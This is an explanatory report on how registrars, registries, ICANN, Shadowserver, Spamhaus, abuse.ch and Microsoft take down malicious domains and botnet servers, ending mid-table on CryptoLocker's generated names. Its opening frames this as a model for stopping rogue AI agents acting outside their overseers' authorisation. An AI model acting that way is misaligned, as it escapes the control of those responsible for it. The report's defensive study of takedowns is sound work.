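# Private coalitions that shut down criminal infrastructure, as a model for stopping rogue AI agents

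## Who are the private defenders, and what can each of them shut off?

In internet security, a takedown cuts criminals off from the domain names and servers they use. Fake bank pages, malicious software and the remote control of hacked computers all need a domain name that other machines can look up and a server that answers them. Criminals mostly rent both from ordinary companies. Police carry out some takedowns, but private bodies do much of the routine work: the companies that sell domain names and servers, non-profit groups that track abuse, publishers of lists of dangerous addresses, and a team of lawyers and investigators at Microsoft.

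This work falls to private defenders largely because private companies in many countries run most of the machinery behind a domain name, while a police force has powers in only one country. In *Introducing… The Registrar of Last Resort*, a talk for the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, Benedict Addis (2016) complained that court orders are slow and stop at borders, and that cooperation between states is slower still. He was equally critical of private action, where he saw competing companies with mixed motives and little accountability. Despite these faults, the arrangement is a possible model for stopping rogue AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools outside the control or authorisation of those responsible for them.

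### One malicious domain, from purchase to victim

Suppose a fraudster wants a .com name that resembles a bank's. The fraudster buys it from a registrar, a company that sells domain names and enters them in the registry. The registry is the organisation that runs a top-level domain, such as .com or .org, and keeps the master list of its names. For each name, the registry publishes the name servers responsible for it, and those machines hold the numerical address of the server where the website sits. The fraudster rents that server from a hosting provider and uploads a copy of the bank's login page. When someone clicks the link in a fraudulent email, software at their internet provider looks up the name, first at the registry and then at the name server, and the browser connects to the address it finds.

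Every company along this path can break it, but the results differ. If the registrar suspends the name, the registry stops publishing it, and the link stops working worldwide once old copies of the entry have expired. The registry can also suspend the name without the registrar, or block a name across its whole top-level domain before anyone registers it. Either company can redirect visitors to a different machine by changing the name's name servers. CircleID's *DNS abuse a litmus test for ICANN* (2023) counts five actions open to registrars and registries, and warns that people often misunderstand their effects. None of the five deletes anything from the fraudster's server, so the fraudster can point a second name at the fake page.

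The operator of the name server, often the registrar or a specialist company, can delete the record that links the domain name to its IP address. That works until the fraudster moves the name to another operator. The hosting provider can remove the page or disconnect the server, which is the only step so far that takes the content itself offline. But the fraudster still controls the name and can point it to another rented server the same day.

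Defenders usually start by sending an abuse report, a notice asking a provider to act against a customer's harmful domain, server or account. A bulletproof host is a hosting provider that ignores such reports as part of its business. Virtualine, whose domain the FBI seized in October 2026, boasted on a hackers' forum about how much abuse it had ignored. From March 2026 it sold a protection plan under which, after a police request, it would move the customer's server to an unrelated shell company and switch it back on. According to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026), police in Germany, Canada and Australia had warned the company since January about child abuse material on one customer's server, and Virtualine kept the server running. Abuse reports don't work on such a host, so defenders have to turn to the registrar,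 the networks that carry its traffic, or the police.

Sometimes the site belongs to an innocent owner, and suspending its domain name punishes the wrong person. SocGholish, a criminal operation active since 2017, hacks legitimate websites and shows their visitors a false browser update containing malware. When police moved against it in June 2026, they took down 106 of the group's own servers and domains. For the nearly 15,000 hacked sites, they instead notified the owners and helped them clean up, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits SocGholish* (2026).

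Defenders can also block connections from the victim's side with a blocklist, a published list of harmful domains or addresses that networks and mail systems refuse to connect to. They can add a name without anyone's consent. The blocklist protects its users for part of the time to removal, which is the time from a stated starting point (registration, detection or report) until a domain or server stops working. Anyone whose network doesn't use the list can still open the fake page.

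A botnet is a set of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The computers regularly contact a command-and-control server for orders, and many find it through a domain name. Some carry a domain generation algorithm, code that computes a new list of possible contact domains, usually every day, so that losing one domain does little to disrupt the botnet. Suspending a control domain cuts off the orders but leaves the computers infected and their owners unaware. Defenders therefore often prefer to redirect the domain to a sinkhole, a server they run that receives the infected computers' traffic in place of the criminals' server and reveals each victim's internet address.

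### Shadowserver: finding the victims

Someone then has to tell those victims, and the Shadowserver Foundation is the largest organisation that does. Volunteers started it in 2004. It now has a full-time team and equipment in 80 countries, according to *Support for Shadowserver 2024*, a notice from the APNIC Foundation, one of its funders. Shadowserver Foundation's *Become a Partner* describes it as a tax-exempt non-profit in the United States with a sister foundation in the Netherlands.

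The Shadowserver Foundation scans the whole of IPv4, the older and still dominant internet address system, many times a day for hacked or badly configured devices. It also runs sinkholes for hundreds of botnets and stores 1.7 billion malware samples. It sends the results free to more than 10,000 organisations and to 201 national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle security incidents for a country. These figures come from the one-page edition of the foundation's *The Shadowserver Alliance* (2026). The number of CERTs was 107 in March 2020, according to the foundation's account of the takedown of the Necurs botnet.

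The Shadowserver Foundation has no authority over anyone's computer, so network owners can ignore its reports, and many do. Police and Microsoft cut the Andromeda botnet off from its operators in late 2017. After that, the sinkholes recorded 1.4 million infected addresses on the busiest day of that year and 3.6 million on a day in September 2019. Shadowserver called the clean-up very slow, despite years of free reports.

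The Shadowserver Foundation has more control over domain names because it created its own registrar, the Registrar of Last Resort, a Dutch non-profit that sells nothing to the public. The registrar takes over malicious names, or registers them before criminals can, and keeps them in quarantine. Addis presented it as a way to relieve registries of acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and of bearing the cost and legal risk. Shadowserver's *Alliance Funding Flyer 2025* (2025) reports that millions of names are in quarantine.

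According to the same flyer, Shadowserver costs $400,000 a month to run, and fewer than 1% of the 9,000 organisations then receiving its reports paid anything. Cisco, its main sponsor for 15 years, withdrew in 2020, and since October 2022 most of the money has come through a membership scheme called the Shadowserver Alliance. Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights* records a $500,000 donation in 2023 from the craigslist founder Craig Newmark, which would cover about five weeks at the 2025 rate.

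The Shadowserver Foundation's paying partners get some say in which threats it sinkholes next. The longer edition of the foundation's *The Shadowserver Alliance* (2026) lists prices from $10,000 for a bronze partner, which gets one vote, to $250,000 or more for a diamond partner, which gets ten. Smaller partners get more votes per dollar, and urgent operational needs override the votes. Still, an organisation that describes itself as a neutral third party lets paying partners help set its priorities, and most of those who depend on its reports have no vote.

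### Spamhaus and abuse.ch: publishing the lists

Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998 to track the addresses that sent spam. The Spamhaus Project is now based in Andorra and describes itself as a non-profit organisation. It says in its privacy notice that it is an SLU, a limited company with a single owner. It publishes blocklists of addresses, domains and whole networks. One of them, DROP ("Don't Route Or Peer"), lists networks so bad that others should exchange no traffic with them. Spamhaus claims that its data protect 4.5 billion users. Use of the lists is voluntary, but so many mail systems use them that a company whose address is listed will find much of its email bouncing. This gives Spamhaus leverage over hosting providers that does not depend on a contract.

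Small and medium-sized organisations may query the lists free for non-commercial use, under Spamhaus's published terms. Larger and commercial users buy the data from a separate sister company, Spamhaus Technology Ltd. The Project's description of itself lists no donors or budget. The sister company's data sales are the visible source of income.

abuse.ch specialises in malware. A Swiss researcher, whom the site calls Roman, founded it in 2008 and ran it in his spare time. Volunteers and companies submit what they find to its platforms: URLhaus collects web addresses that spread malware, MalwareBazaar collects samples, and ThreatFox collects technical traces such as the addresses of control servers. By November 2024 contributors had shared 3.2 million malware sites, by the count of abuse.ch (2024). Network operators, security companies and police draw on the data, but abuse.ch itself cannot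 switch off any of the sites.

The two organisations have grown closer without merging. abuse.ch (2022) announced that Spamhaus Technology had become the primary licensee of its data on 1 August 2022, because one person could no longer keep the project going. abuse.ch (2025) added that infrastructure costs had risen sharply, outages were regular, and other companies were building products on the free data while the founder looked for sponsors. By 2025, Spamhaus had put in hundreds of thousands of dollars and thousands of hours of work.

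The Swiss company abuse.ch AG operates the abuse.ch platforms, and Spamhaus Technology remains the primary licensee, according to abuse.ch's *Terms of Use* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026. Spamhaus Technology's *About Us* calls the pairing the "Spamhaus-abuse.ch Alliance". The two companies are legally separate, but abuse.ch AG's independence is harder to judge because the terms do not identify its shareholders.

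In 2026 abuse.ch gets its money from commercial users, who may need a paid subscription through Spamhaus to use URLhaus, MalwareBazaar and ThreatFox. Non-profit users pay nothing within volume limits, and Feodo Tracker, a list of botnet control servers, is free for everyone. In 2025 abuse.ch promised free access to those who contribute data, but companies must first contribute for six months while paying. Then abuse.ch or Spamhaus reviews whether their data are worth a free account.

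### Registrars, registries and ICANN

Registrars and registries are mostly businesses that earn their money from domain name fees. Their contracts with ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), the non-profit that coordinates the domain system, oblige them to act against paying customers. Until 2024 the contract required registrars only to take "reasonable and prompt steps" to investigate and respond to abuse reports, which Domain Incite, a trade news site, considered barely enforceable. Since 5 April 2024, a registrar with "actionable evidence" that a name is being used for DNS abuse (abuse of the Domain Name System) must promptly take the action reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. ICANN's *Advisory* on the new duty quotes the clause in full.

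Registries have a matching duty, but a registry may meet it by passing the case to the registrar, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN approves domain takedown rules*. Under ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, the meaning of "promptly" depends on the circumstances of each case, not on a fixed number of hours.

The contract also defines abuse narrowly. Com Laude's *Global amendment to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, a notice from a registrar, reproduces the list: malware, botnets, phishing (fake pages or messages that steal passwords), pharming (secretly diverting people to false sites), and spam when it delivers one of the other four. An online shop selling counterfeit handbags falls outside the definition, even though its sales are illegal.

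ICANN can put pressure on the companies that hold its contracts. In the first two months of enforcement, that pressure led registrars to suspend 2,528 domain names and disable 328 phishing sites, according to ICANN (2024). The contractual duty covers generic top-level domains such as .com. Registries for country codes such as .de or .ru follow their own rules and national law, and defenders have to ask for their help.

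### Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, active since 2008, files civil lawsuits against the people behind criminal infrastructure, often without knowing their names. It usually starts by seeking a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that a judge may grant before the defendant is told of the case, and that can direct registries to hand over domains. In several cases the court has also appointed a court monitor, who can approve the seizure of new domains under an existing order without a new lawsuit. For routine work, the unit has a programme based on copyright law, chiefly the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Microsoft presents as a way to enforce repeatedly without formal litigation.

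Microsoft pays for all this, and the unit's stated purpose is to protect the company's customers. Microsoft is unlikely to sue criminals who leave those customers alone, if only because a plaintiff must show harm. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists 39 operations between February 2010 and June 2026, an average of more than two a year. Microsoft did not lead all of them. In the 2021 action against the Emotet botnet, for instance, police led and Microsoft supplied intelligence and analysis.

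A US court order also has a geographical limit. In March 2020, acting against the Necurs botnet, Microsoft obtained an order that bound five registries based in the United States. But the botnet's algorithm could produce domain names under dozens of top-level domains, many of them country codes outside the court's reach. The Shadowserver Foundation reported that it and its Registrar of Last Resort secured voluntary action from 22 country-code registries. Microsoft and the security company Bitsight ran the sinkholes, and the addresses of about 155,000 infected machines a day went out to CERTs and network owners.

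### The partners they rely on

As in the Necurs case, the last step is carried out by organizations that can reach the victims. A CERT warns network owners in its own country. An internet provider can identify which customer is using an IP address and can block its customers' connections to a control server.

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which organisations in one sector exchange warnings, can join Microsoft's lawsuits as a co-plaintiff and testify to the harm its members have suffered. The health sector's ISAC did so in 2023 against criminal copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing security. An ISAC for non-governmental organisations joined the 2024 case against Star Blizzard, a Russian state-affiliated hacking group.

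Police are still needed to make arrests and physically seize servers, but they depend on private data. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 13 countries took part in Operation Ramz, an INTERPOL-led operation in the Middle East and North Africa that ended with 201 arrests and the seizure of 53 servers. According to Senki's *CEO’s Wake Up!*, INTERPOL credited Shadowserver and four security companies with helping to find malicious servers. The article is an appeal for Shadowserver funding and plays up Shadowserver's role.

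The action against Sality, a botnet then 23 years old, divided the work similarly on 31 August 2026. Sality's infected machines passed orders to one another, so there was no single control domain for a registrar to suspend. The security company CrowdStrike drew the machines into its sinkholes, investigators in four countries seized the domains that held the malware files, and Shadowserver took on notifying victims, according to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026).

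Several of these actors can shut something off on their own, but none of them controls the whole path from name to victim:

| Actor | What it can shut off | Legal basis | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Any name it sold, by suspension or redirection | Customer contract; ICANN contract for generic domains | Content stays on the server; the buyer can take a new name |
| Registry | Any name in its top-level domain, including names nobody has registered yet | Own policy; ICANN contract or national law; court order | No power over other top-level domains |
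| ICANN | Nothing directly; it can enforce its contracts | Contracts with registries and registrars | Country-code domains set their own rules |
| Name server operator | The link between a name and a server | Customer contract | The buyer can switch operators |
| Hosting provider | The page or the server | Customer contract; local law | Bulletproof hosts refuse; the customer can move |
| Shadowserver | Criminals' contact with infected computers, through sinkholes and quarantined names | Consent of registries, or a court order | Cannot make anyone clean a computer |
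| Spamhaus | Mail and connections at networks that use its lists | Each network's choice | No effect on other networks |
| abuse.ch | Nothing directly; others block or report on its data | Voluntary sharing and licences | Depends on others to act |
| Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit | Domains and servers covered by a court order or copyright notice | Civil law; copyright law | Must show harm; US orders do not bind foreign registries |
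| National CERT | Usually nothing directly; it warns network owners | National mandate | Powers differ by country |
| Internet provider | Its own customers' connections to harmful addresses | Customer contract; national law | Other providers' customers stay exposed |
| Industry group (ISAC) | Nothing directly; it strengthens a lawsuit | Its standing as a plaintiff | Needs a case to join |
| Police | Domains and servers, by seizure | Criminal law | Need foreign help across borders |

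## How does an abuse report get a domain or server removed without a court?

An abuse report has no legal force. It works only if a company that controls the domain or server reads it, believes it and decides to act against its own customer. The sender has to find the malicious page, prove what it does, reach the right company and check that the page is gone. URLhaus, the abuse.ch platform for web addresses that spread malware, automates much of this work.

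### A URLhaus report, from submission to removal

Suppose an analyst receives an email with a link to a Word document that infects any computer opening it. The analyst logs in to URLhaus and submits the link. abuse.ch refuses anonymous submissions, to keep out false entries, but contributors can hide their names from the public. According to abuse.ch's *URLhaus API*, the link must lead directly to a harmful file that is online at the time of submission. abuse.ch does not accept phishing pages, adware or shortened links that only redirect, and it may ban contributors who repeatedly break these rules.

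URLhaus then collects its own evidence by downloading whatever the link delivers and recording the file's hash, a digital fingerprint. Some criminals deliver malware only to visitors from one country. A contributor can mark such a link, and URLhaus will try to fetch the file from an internet address in that country.

Some malicious pages are hidden from some visitors, so a provider that opens a reported link from another location may find nothing wrong and close the case. At a February 2025 webinar held by eco, a German internet industry association, speakers from Spamhaus and the domain company Team Internet advised people reporting abuse to send screenshots and connection logs, and to explain any trick used to hide the page.

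The next step is to choose the right company to contact. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Commission, distinguishes domains that criminals registered themselves from those they hacked. If criminals registered the domain to spread malware, both the registrar and the hosting provider should act. If they hacked someone else's website, the site's operator or the hosting provider should clean it up and leave the domain running. In data from the second quarter of 2021, about 41% of the domains spreading malware and 25% of those used for phishing appeared to have been hacked.

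The hosting provider is involved in both cases. URLhaus sends its reports to the owner of the network that hosts the malware. The organisations that allocate internet addresses keep public records of who holds them, usually with an email address for abuse reports. URLhaus looks up that email address in a database of abuse contacts.

abuse.ch's *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018) describes how many abuse contact addresses proved useless after URLhaus began sending automated reports in June of that year. Some mailboxes didn't exist and others were full. Spam filters rejected reports because they contained the malicious links being reported. Some providers accepted email only from existing customers, and others wanted the sender to click a confirmation link or fill in a web form. A person sending one report can get past most of these obstacles, but a system that sends hundreds a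 day can't.

If the report arrives, the provider has to decide whether its customer is a criminal or another victim. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* illustrates the choice with two invented cases. In one, a new customer's five-day-old domain shows only what looks like a large bank's login page. The registrar suspends the domain within two business days and may lock it to stop the customer from moving it to another registrar.

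In the other case, a phishing page appears on one franchisee's part of a car dealership's website. The dealership has owned the domain for three years and uses it for company email and its other franchisees' sites. The registrar can only switch off the entire domain, so it tells the dealership to remove the page by a set date. The evidence of phishing is equally good in both cases, but the registrar acts differently here because switching off the domain would also take down the email and the other sites.

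A hosting provider has more precise options, such as deleting the malicious file. On a hacked site, someone also has to fix the weakness that let the criminals in, or the criminals can put the file back. URLhaus keeps checking the link and marks it offline once it no longer delivers malware. In 2018, links took about three days on average to go offline after a report.

Other defenders can block a malicious link before the provider acts. URLhaus passes its links to blocklist publishers and produces its own lists, most of which it updates every five minutes. Its lists of whole domains leave out the million most popular websites, because blocking one of those over a single bad file would affect too many people. Networks can still block the exact address of a malicious file on those sites.

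According to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, its URLhaus project has collected 3.8 million malware sites, issued more than 4 million takedown notices and "helped" take down more than 3 million sites. The last figure may include sites that would have gone offline without a notice, because criminals abandon some sites and owners clean up others unprompted.

### How a Spamhaus listing puts pressure on a provider

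A hosting provider has little to lose by ignoring URLhaus unless someone penalizes it for doing so. Spamhaus can penalize it through the Spamhaus Blocklist, a list of internet addresses that send spam, host malware or phishing pages, or control botnets. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, the list also covers companies that knowingly provide services to spammers and criminals.

People make these listings by hand. Word to the Wise's *Help! We're on Spamhaus' list* (2017), a guide for bulk email senders, explains that a spam listing generally follows hundreds or thousands of messages to spam traps, email addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail. Spamhaus can also publish an informational listing first. This warns the provider but blocks nothing, according to the Spamhaus policy that Egressif, a software vendor, quotes on its website.

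If the provider does nothing, Spamhaus can widen the listing. Under its policy, it may add the addresses of the provider's own infrastructure, then larger ranges of customer addresses, and finally the whole network or other networks connected with it. In the talk *Policy in Action*, Spamhaus's industry liaison (Stith, 2024) told network operators that this is a last resort, used very rarely, for when a provider doesn't answer, refuses to act, fails to fix the problem or lies about having fixed it.

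A wider listing hurts the provider far more than the original one. If it covers the provider's own mail servers, the provider's messages to its customers bounce. If it covers a range of customer addresses, businesses that did nothing wrong have their email blocked too, and they complain or leave. The provider then has to weigh one abusive customer's fees against everyone else's. Spamhaus gets its leverage from harm to those other customers, so escalating always risks harming innocent people.

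Even a wide listing may not end the abuse. Stith described a block of about 1,000 addresses on the network of KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, where Spamhaus found thousands of domains, all used for scams. Spamhaus listed the block, but new scam domains kept appearing on it. Its researchers then looked for features the domains shared, and any new domain that matches the pattern now automatically gets a bad reputation immediately. This protected the networks that use Spamhaus's data but left the scammers' servers running.

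The provider responsible for an address has to apply to get it off the list. A business whose server is listed must first fix the problem and then persuade its provider to apply. The provider explains what it did, for example that it disconnected a spammer's server and deleted the domain records pointing to it. Spamhaus charges nothing and warns that anyone selling removals is running a scam. It rebuilds the list every five minutes, so an approved removal takes effect quickly. But Spamhaus alone decides, and according to Word to the Wise, the person who created a listing also handles the request to remove it.

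Critics object to this concentration of power. De Joode (2020) compared Spamhaus to a "combined privatised police, court and penal force" in *botnet controllers*, a July 2020 post to a mailing list for European network operators. He argued that Spamhaus sometimes hurts lawful businesses, such as VPN services and hosting companies that don't manage their customers' servers. He wanted clear policies, a fast and open complaints procedure, and some form of arbitration, so that personal preferences couldn't decide a case.

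Another operator, Jordi Palet Martinez, defended Spamhaus in the same discussion. Spamhaus had listed some of his addresses years earlier and removed them without difficulty after he got in touch. He argued that Spamhaus only publishes information, that each network decides whether to use it, and that Spamhaus owes its strong position to trust rather than a government contract. De Joode had already rejected the argument that use is voluntary, because so many organisations rely on the lists. Palet Martinez is right that the networks receiving email can stop using Spamhaus at any time, but a provider on the list has no say in whether they do.

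Spamhaus's own defence is that it is careful. Stith stressed evidence throughout his talk and said that services like Spamhaus judge techniques and not users. Spamhaus has also defended individual decisions in public. In a reply printed by The Register (2010), it explained its objection to a service that scanned websites and emailed automated warnings to any address it found there. Anyone could start a scan, and the warnings went to people who could not fix the problem, so Spamhaus considered the service abusive. (People who send automated abuse reports run a similar risk if they choose their recipients carelessly.)

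But careful people also make mistakes, and a provider that disagrees with Spamhaus can appeal only to Spamhaus. In one of Stith's examples, Spamhaus listed 256 addresses preventively because it had linked the company leasing them, Stellar Group, to a bulletproof host. The listing may well have been right, but it relied on a judgement about a company's identity and history, and an outsider should be able to review that kind of judgement. De Joode's arbitration could happen after the listing, so it need not delay the blocking.

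### What ICANN has required since April 2024

ICANN's current abuse rules for generic domains are stricter than the ones they replaced. Under the old contracts, many companies thought they only had to acknowledge a report, according to CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023). The registries and registrars themselves opened negotiations with ICANN in December 2022, and its board approved the resulting rules in January 2024.

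A registrar must act once it has "actionable evidence" of a kind of abuse listed in the contract. ICANN explains the term as enough readily available information to make a reasonable decision about whether the abuse is happening. For phishing, a good report includes a screenshot, the full web address and the name of the organisation the page imitates. If something is missing, the registrar must investigate rather than close the case, and it should consider what it can reasonably see for itself, such as the page and the customer's account activity.

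ICANN also requires registrars to make reporting easier. They must provide an email address or web form that is easy to reach from their homepage, accept reports without a login, and send a receipt with the domain and date so that the sender can later prove they reported it. These rules remove some of the obstacles that abuse.ch met in 2018, but they help less with automated reporting because a registrar may still insist on a web form. They also don't bind hosting providers, which receive most of URLhaus's reports, unless those providers also sell domains.

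A registry must either act itself or pass the case to the registrar. ICANN considers the registrar better placed to deal with a single customer, and the registry better placed when the abuse involves many customers or several registrars. Neither the registry nor the registrar has to break its own country's law to comply.

Anyone who thinks a registrar or registry has ignored good evidence of abuse can complain to ICANN. Its compliance staff check the evidence and may test whether the domain still works. If they open a case, the company must explain what it did, when it did it and why that was prompt, or why the evidence was not good enough to act on. If the company still doesn't fix the problem, ICANN sends it a formal notice of breach. ICANN can then suspend or end a registrar's accreditation, which the registrar needs to sell generic domains, or begin to terminate a registry's contract.

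ICANN has rarely had to go that far. It reported that in the first six months it opened 192 investigations and sent breach notices to one registry and one registrar. Most of the domain suspensions it credited to its enforcement in the first two months therefore probably came from companies that complied before receiving a formal breach notice. Still, 192 investigations is a small number compared with the millions of malware links that URLhaus alone has collected. The contract can reduce abuse on a large scale only if registrars act on ordinary reports without waiting for ICANN.

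Governments saw the amendments as a first step. In July 2023, their advisory committee at ICANN, the GAC, asked for formal policy development to follow, the procedure through which the ICANN community writes further rules for registries and registrars. The GAC's early 2024 briefing, *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, records that ICANN and the companies' negotiators supported the request, and that governments were preparing to ask ICANN what would trigger enforcement and which standards it would apply. Those questions are sensible because the contract relies so much on vague words like "promptly" and "reasonable".

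### Trusted notifiers

Checking a report takes time. Some registries, registrars and hosting providers have agreed to do less checking for certain organisations, called trusted notifiers, usually because those organisations' earlier reports were accurate. In 2018 abuse.ch asked hosting providers to build a system that would let trusted senders submit reports in bulk.

ICANN's rules allow trusted notifier arrangements. A registry may take evidence from police, its own "trusted or recognized sources" or anyone else. It must still reasonably determine that the domain is being used for abuse. It can give more weight to a trusted notifier's report, but it remains responsible for the decision.

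That responsibility is harder to exercise when software makes the decision. Sven Krohlas of Spamhaus told the eco webinar that some registrars and hosting providers were moving towards automated decisions based on structured reports. He recommended X-ARF, a standard format that a provider's software can read and sort. Automation makes an accurate notifier much more useful, but a notifier's mistake can then take a legitimate site offline before anyone at the provider has looked at it.

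Spamhaus trusts some providers in a similar way. According to Word to the Wise, if Spamhaus trusts an email company, it will probably list only an IP address ending in .0 and leave the company to deal with its customer. Such an address doesn't normally send mail, so the listing works mainly as a warning. A less trusted company is more likely to have its working addresses blocked.

### Copyright notices against malware servers

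Microsoft's Statutory Automated Disruption program also sends providers notices, but these carry a legal threat. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can ask a hosting provider to remove infringing material without first going to court. Microsoft uses this law against command-and-control servers, much as film studios and record companies use it against pirated copies.

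Microsoft bases its copyright claim about these servers on the code that runs on them. Programs written for Windows use Microsoft's application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program call functions that Microsoft has written. Microsoft's investigators very often found these APIs in the malware they took apart. Their terms of use include copyright rules, so Microsoft argues that criminals who use the APIs illegally are infringing its copyright.

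The legal basis is less secure than Microsoft sometimes suggests. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer at the Digital Crimes Unit, said in an interview published by Microsoft that US courts ruled in *Google v. Oracle* in 2021 that APIs are copyrightable. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Disrupting Cracked Cobalt Strike* (2024), he said more precisely that Google won because its copying was fair use, and that the principle that copyright covers APIs survived. The Supreme Court only assumed that principle for the sake of argument. Microsoft therefore relies on an earlier appeals court ruling and on the judges who, according to Boscovich, have since accepted the argument in Microsoft's own cases.

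Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool, is a simpler case. Fortra sells it under licence, and criminals use cracked copies, which infringe copyright regardless of how the law on APIs develops.

A US hosting provider has good reason to comply with a copyright notice. If it leaves the material up after a valid notice, it can lose the DMCA's protection against copyright claims and face heavy damages. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects it from most lawsuits over what its customers put online, but not from copyright claims. Boscovich complained that some providers are slow to act because of Section 230.

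Boscovich illustrated the danger by citing a Virginia jury's award of about $1 billion against an internet provider. His description fits the music industry's case against Cox Communications, but an appeals court threw out those damages in February 2024, six months before the podcast appeared. The billion-dollar figure therefore exaggerates a real threat.

Jason Lyons, an investigator at Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, explained on the podcast how Microsoft automated the process for Cobalt Strike, from detection to notice. Microsoft gathers suspicious addresses from its antivirus software and from services that scan the internet. Its software contacts each server and downloads a beacon, the small program that Cobalt Strike places on a victim's computer. Each beacon contains a watermark that identifies the licence. If the watermark is on Fortra's list of forged, stolen and compromised licences,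 the system emails a notice to the hosting provider. Lyons said the system sends a couple of thousand emails a day. Police can ask Microsoft to hold back a notice if taking down the server would damage an investigation.

Microsoft had tried the copyright argument earlier against the Necurs and ZLoader botnets. More recently it added Lumma to the program's targets. Lumma is malware that steals passwords and other data, and it infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025. Microsoft and its partners first seized about 2,300 of Lumma's domains. Microsoft now uses the program's notices against new servers as they appear, to stop the operators from rebuilding.

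It is hard to know how well the notices work by themselves. According to Boscovich, no US provider contested the action against Cobalt Strike. But Microsoft and Fortra had obtained federal court orders, because the usual exchange of notices and replies takes time. The providers were obeying a court order as well as a copyright notice, so their cooperation shows little about what they would have done with the notice alone.

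Outside the United States, Microsoft cannot use the DMCA to force anyone to act. Microsoft describes the program as using "equivalent international statutes", but Boscovich said on the podcast that no exact equivalent exists. Microsoft has more than 30 templates and adapts its notices to the country. Those sent to China follow local rules on whom to contact. Boscovich reported good results in many foreign jurisdictions and singled out the European Union as very helpful. Microsoft also shares its notices with foreign registries and security companies, because a copyright violation often breaches a customer's contract with the company, which gives the company grounds to act.

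With thousands of automated notices a day, even a low error rate would affect some legitimate servers. This is a serious concern with Cobalt Strike because licensed testers use the same software as criminals, and Microsoft's antivirus program treats every copy as malware. The main safeguard is the comparison with Fortra's list, but it can fail if Fortra's records are out of date or if a customer whose licence was stolen keeps using it. Malware that merely contains Microsoft's APIs needs a different check, because many harmless programs contain them too and only its malicious behaviour distinguishes it.

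The law lets a customer who receives a wrong notice object by sending a counter-notice. Unless the copyright owner then sues, the provider may restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, which is a long wait for a company whose server is offline. A counter-notice requires a name and address, which criminals have good reason not to give, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that the notices are accurate. The provider also has little incentive to catch mistakes, because it risks damages if it wrongly leaves a server running but usually only one customer's fees if it wrongly shuts one down.

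## How do sinkholes work, and how are thousands of domain names blocked in advance?

An abuse report deals with one domain or server that criminals are already using, so it doesn't help much against a botnet whose software computes hundreds of new contact domains every day. Defenders therefore try to block most of those domains before the criminals can use them, and point a few at sinkholes to find out which computers are infected.

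### From the infected computer to the network owner

To sinkhole a domain, the registrar or registry changes the entry that lists its name servers. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, a study by Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2019, describes a malicious domain that the FBI seized. Before the seizure, the domain's entry listed four name servers at a commercial company. Afterwards it listed two FBI servers, which gave every visitor the address of an FBI machine. Less often, defenders keep the name server's name but change its address.

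The infected computers keep looking up the domain, but they now connect to the sinkhole. Some sinkholes imitate the criminals' control server, because malware that gets no answer may try another domain. Suspending the domain, or putting it "on hold", would also cut the criminals off, but it would not identify the victims.

For each connection, a sinkhole can record the time, the internet address it came from and whatever the malware sent. Search engines and researchers' scanners connect to sinkholes too. Malware tends to ask for particular files or send messages in a format that analysts know from reverse-engineering the code. Operators can therefore usually distinguish scanners from infected computers by the content of the request, but a researcher who runs the malware in a laboratory still looks like a victim.

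The number of IP addresses can differ from the number of infected computers. A home connection's address may change, so one computer appears twice, while all the computers in an office may share one address. Some malware sends an identifier for each infected machine. In operations where these identifiers were reliable, the Shadowserver Foundation typically found about one machine per address, because the two errors roughly cancelled out.

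The sinkhole's operator can't see who owns an infected computer, so Shadowserver passes the data on in its daily reports. At the time of the Necurs operation in March 2020, these reports could reach 107 national response teams covering 136 countries, and over 4,600 network owners. An internet provider can match the IP address and the recorded time to a customer and tell that customer to remove the malware.

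Shadowserver has published how long it took for the number of infected addresses to fall by half in several botnets:

| Botnet | Most addresses seen in a day | Time to fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos.C (2013) | 43,124 | 1 day |
| Pushdo (2013) | 375,898 | About 1 month |
| Kelihos.E (2017) | 58,318 | About 2 months |
| Grum (2012) | 153,186 | About 3 months |
| Cutwail (2014) | 36,662 | About 9 months, with repeated rebuilds |

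These figures don't show how much the reports helped. Botnets also shrink because people replace old computers, and Kelihos.C lost half its addresses too quickly for the reports to be the likely cause. Publicity may also help. Addis and Garrick's *Botnet Takedowns* reports that after the 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus, malware that stole banking passwords, the number of British addresses reaching the sinkhole fell by two-thirds and many people installed antivirus tools.

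India and Vietnam were among the most infected countries in eight of the nine snapshots that Shadowserver compared. Shadowserver suggested several possible reasons, including small security budgets, old computers, unlicensed software and owners who didn't know that free reports existed.

### The arithmetic of generated names

Infected computers run a domain generation algorithm, which turns the date and a fixed starting value, called a seed, into a list of domain names. The criminal runs the same algorithm, so they know which names the infected computers will look up each day without contacting those computers.

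CryptoLocker, malware that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, produced 1,000 possible names a day across seven top-level domains. Addis and Garrick list one name from each for 1 April 2014, together with the registry responsible:

| Generated name | Top-level domain | Registry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| avyrwkqfybrxsy | .com | Verisign (US) | Sinkholed under court order |
| natuwpmsqjecsm | .net | Verisign (US) | Sinkholed under court order |
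| aksgduuoktdyac | .biz | Neustar (US) | Sinkholed under court order |
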